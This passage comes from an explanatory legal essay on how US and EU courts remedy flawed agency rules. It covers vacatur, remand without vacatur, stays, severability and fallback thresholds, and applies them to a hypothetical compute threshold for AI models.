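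The D.C. Circuit set out the usual test in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). Congress had told the NRC to recover its budget through fees on the companies it licensed. The NRC exempted nonprofit colleges, partly because they could not pass the fees on to customers. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium for reactor fuel, said it couldn't either. The judges found the NRC's answer inadequate but left the fees in force. They weighed how serious the flaw was, and so how likely the agency was to have chosen wrongly, against the disruption that vacatur would cause. The NRC had a real chance of repairing its explanation. If the court vacated the fees, the NRC would have to refund them and might never get the money back.

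A court is more likely to vacate a rule when the agency lacked authority to issue it than when the agency failed to answer a comment, because the agency can often write the missing answer and keep its threshold. A court can also leave a decision in place despite a gap in reasoning if vacating it would be too disruptive. According to an NRC account of the litigation over the Seabrook nuclear plant, the judges wanted more explanation but left the plant's license in place because vacating it would have been "immensely disruptive".

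A challenger who thinks a threshold is too weak usually doesn't want the court to vacate it. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit left EPA's fine-particle limit of 15 micrograms in force while the agency reconsidered it, because an inadequate limit protected people better than none. The safety group in the compute example should likewise ask the court to leave the 10^26 threshold in place.

Some judges think the APA requires courts to vacate unlawful agency action, because section 706 says that a court "shall" set it aside. Judge Randolph argued this in the second cable case. The Fifth Circuit treats vacatur as the default, and it applied that rule to a disputed calculation in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026). The case concerned a federal law that protects patients from surprise bills by doctors outside their insurer's network. The insurer and the doctor settle the rest of the bill, using the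 insurer's median contract rate as a reference. Three departments had told insurers to include "ghost rates" in that median. These rates appear in contracts for services that the doctor never performs, and can be as low as $1. The court held that including them violated the statute.

The government warned that insurers would need a long time to recalculate their medians and that patients might lose protection meanwhile. The judges answered that the APA contains no "too-big-to-vacate principle", and that the departments could choose not to penalize insurers for using the old figures. The departments had followed that policy since a district judge vacated the method in August 2023, and they extended it in April 2026. Stonecipher (2026) told the court on the doctors' behalf, in *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority*, that the extension showed vacatur had caused little disruption. The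 extension also showed that vacatur had changed little in practice, since insurers could still use the unlawful figures more than two and a half years later.

### Whether vacatur protects everyone

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case, unless the parties need an order that broad. An injunction bars officials from enforcing a rule, whereas vacatur removes the rule itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) notes that the Court did not consider vacatur or stays under the APA.

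The Trump administration argues that "set aside" only tells a judge to disregard the rule in the case at hand. Judge Ho, who agreed with the result in the medical-billing case, finds that reading plausible. The APA's list of remedies in section 703 doesn't include vacatur. He also objects that a challenger needs to win only one lawsuit to defeat a rule nationwide, while the government has to win them all. Judge Mizelle of a federal district court in Florida went further in September 2026. *District Court Declares Vacatur (Likely) Unconstitutional* (Blackman, 2026) reports that she thinks vacatur of a rule would probably be unconstitutional even if Congress clearly authorized it.

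Decades of practice are on the other side. Notice & Comment quotes Justice Kavanaugh's view that "text, history, precedent, and common sense" support vacatur, and JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* reports that Chief Justice Roberts called the government's position "fairly radical". The history can help either side. *Wurman on “Set Aside”* (Solum 2026) reproduces a summary of new research on two 1938 statutes that first let courts set aside regulations. One of them allowed this only "in so far as it is applicable to the petitioner". Congress therefore knew of a narrow version of the remedy but left those words out of the APA eight years later.

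On October 14, 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to settle the question in the medical-billing case. A statistical model in Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) estimates a 76 percent chance that the Court will take the case. The Court does not appear to have decided whether to take it by early December. If the government wins, an agency could keep enforcing an unlawful rule against everyone who hasn't sued, potentially for years, as the law professor Aditya Bamzai says in Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026). One developer might then escape a compute threshold that still bound its competitors, each of which would have to sue separately. A ruling on section 706 might not settle what courts can order under statutes that send challenges straight to a court of appeals,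 because those statutes often define the court's powers in their own words.

### Stopping the number before judgment

Suing does not suspend a rule, but Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone the rule's effective date to prevent irreparable injury while the case continues. Courts generally apply the test from *Nken v. Holder* (2009) and consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports a ruling that such a stay can cover everyone, not just the plaintiffs.

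Courts disagree about whether compliance costs are irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit has said since 1985 that lost money rarely counts unless it threatens the company's survival. The Fifth Circuit more readily finds irreparable harm, because a company that wins usually can't recover its compliance costs from the government. A developer that had to publish trade secrets would have a good argument in either court, because it couldn't make them secret again.

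Two rules for power plants show how much a stay can matter. No court stayed EPA's 2012 limits on mercury, and by the time the plants' owners won *Michigan v. EPA* in June 2015, most plants had complied or were about to. The D.C. Circuit left the limits in force that December, and EPA supplied the missing finding on cost the following April. In February 2016, before any court had ruled on EPA's plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants, the Supreme Court stayed it by five votes to four. The plan never took effect, and EPA repealed it in 2019, three years before the Court rejected its legal basis in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

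### What falls with the number

If a court strikes down one part of a rule, it keeps the rest only if the agency would have adopted the rest alone and the rest still works without the lost part. In *Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (FindLaw), a federal judge vacated most of a medical privacy rule but kept its changes to one section, except for three provisions. An AI rule may be harder to divide. If the duties to test models, report results and keep a safety plan all apply to models above 10^26 operations, striking down that threshold leaves no one subject to any of them. A separate threshold for biological models could survive if it had its own evidence. A severability clause helps, but the agency must also explain why the remaining parts make sense without the lost one, as *Ohio v. EPA* showed.

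When a court vacates a rule, the previous rule normally returns. OSHA's 1989 rule on 428 workplace chemicals changed 212 existing limits, left 52 unchanged, and set limits for 164 substances that had none. After the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in 1992, the old limits returned, and the 164 substances again had no federal limit. Similarly, if a court vacated an agency's first compute threshold, no threshold would remain. If the agency later lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and lost in court, the 10^26 threshold would return, even if no one still considered it reasonable.

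A court that vacates a rule won't necessarily tell the agency what to do next. LAW.co's *Montefiore Medical Center v. Kennedy* (2026) summarizes a decision that vacated a 2023 Medicare payment rule but declined to order the agency to pay the hospital under its pre-2004 policy.

An agency should therefore write a fallback into the rule. For example, if a court finds 10^26 too low, a threshold of 3 × 10^26 could apply until the agency issues a new one. The agency would have to take comments on the second figure and justify it separately, because the challenger can attack that one too. Congress can provide a safer fallback by putting a default number in the statute and letting the agency replace it, since a court would not ask Congress to explain the default. Executive Order 14110 used the same design for its reporting duties.

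### How long a replacement takes

The table gives the time between a court's ruling and the agency's next decision. The last column applies Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

| Rule | Court's ruling | Agency's next decision | In force meanwhile | Fall in compute needed over the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene, 1 ppm | July 1980 | September 1987 | The old limit, 10 ppm | 400,000-fold |
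| Fine particles, 15 micrograms | February 2009 | December 2012 | The challenged limit | 900-fold |
| Ozone limit for plants, 0.075 ppm | July 2013 | October 2015 | The challenged limit | 50-fold |
| Mercury from power plants | June 2015 | April 2016 | The challenged limits | 4-fold |

The benzene figure is only an illustration, since the sixfold rate may not last seven years. But at that rate, even the nine months EPA took to add a cost finding for mercury would make a compute threshold four times too high. For benzene, OSHA had to produce the risk assessment it had skipped. In 1987 it estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at 1 ppm. Nicholson and Landrigan estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually kill between 30 and 490 workers (*Quantitative Assessment of Lives Lost Due to Delay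 in the Regulation of Occupational Exposure to Benzene*, 1989).

A court may send back the agency's new decision too. EPA's 2015 ozone limit to protect plants again used an eight-hour average, and the D.C. Circuit sent it back in 2019. An agency can act faster if it drops the limit instead of revising it. EPA deleted its chromium limits for sewage sludge 11 months after losing in court in 1994.

Part of the delay arises because agencies have often closed the file and reassigned the staff by the time a court rules, a finding Daugirdas cites in a law review article on remand without vacatur. An agency with a compute threshold could avoid this delay by keeping its tests and calculations up to date, which a yearly review would require anyway.

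A yearly threshold may expire before a court rules on it. On October 15, 2026, Clement (2026), in *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, vacated the rate that telephone companies had to pay into a subsidy fund for the last quarter of 2025. That ruling could still affect who owes money, but a ruling on last year's compute threshold would do less for a developer that had already tested its model and published the results. Courts can hear a recurring dispute even if each instance ends too soon for review, so the developer might still get a decision that guides the next threshold.

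### What EU courts order

When the EU courts annul an act, they treat it as void from the start. If the Commission raised the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and a court annulled the change, the 10^25 threshold would apply as if it had never changed. Developers that had relied on the higher figure would then have duties they thought did not apply to them.

Article 264 TFEU lets the EU courts keep some or all of an annulled act's effects in place. In the Meta and TikTok fee cases, the General Court did this for at most 12 months from the date the judgments become final. The Commission appealed, so those 12 months have not started. The General Court had set a similar time limit in 2018 when it annulled the looser emission limits for diesel cars. Keeping an annulled act's effects resembles remand without vacatur, but American courts often set no deadline.

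An appeal can also keep an annulled regulation in force. Manufacturers won the annulment of titanium dioxide's cancer classification in November 2022, but the appeals meant they had to follow the classification for almost three more years.

A challenger can ask the court's president to suspend the act until the court rules. The challenger must show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the president weighs both sides' interests. Financial loss seldom qualifies, because the challenger can in principle claim compensation later. In February 2024, ByteDance failed to show urgency in its request to suspend TikTok's designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act.

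Amazon asked the General Court to suspend its duties under the Digital Services Act to offer shoppers recommendations not based on profiling and to publish a database of its advertisements. On September 27, 2023, the court's president refused to suspend the first duty but suspended publication of the database, because it might reveal confidential information about Amazon's advertising business. Amazon still had to compile the database. Six months later, on March 27, 2024, the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension because the Commission had not had a chance to answer some of Amazon's arguments. He then considered the request himself and refused it. He accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the harm of delaying the Act's aims, possibly for years.

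### When the challenger mainly wants time

A developer may care more about releasing its next model before the duties apply than about the threshold. Each order a court could issue has a different value for that developer than for the regulator.

| Order | For the regulator | For a challenger who wants time |
|---|---|---|
| US stay | It can't enforce the threshold, but it can start repairing the record | The best result, even if the challenger later loses |
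| Vacatur | It needs a new rule unless a fallback or an older threshold applies | Gains the length of a new rulemaking, often years |
| Remand without vacatur | It can enforce the threshold while it repairs its reasons | Gains almost nothing |
| EU suspension | It usually loses only some duties, and only for a time | Gains months on those duties |
| EU annulment with effects kept | It has a deadline but no gap in enforcement | Gains nothing unless the Commission misses the deadline |

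A developer challenging a threshold rule should ask for a stay as soon as the rule appears, focusing on the duties that would do irreversible harm. A regulator can make a stay harder to get by phasing in the duties. It could require confidential test reports at once but delay their publication for a year, by which time a court may have ruled. The developer would then have to argue that handing over a confidential report causes irreparable harm, which is much harder to show.
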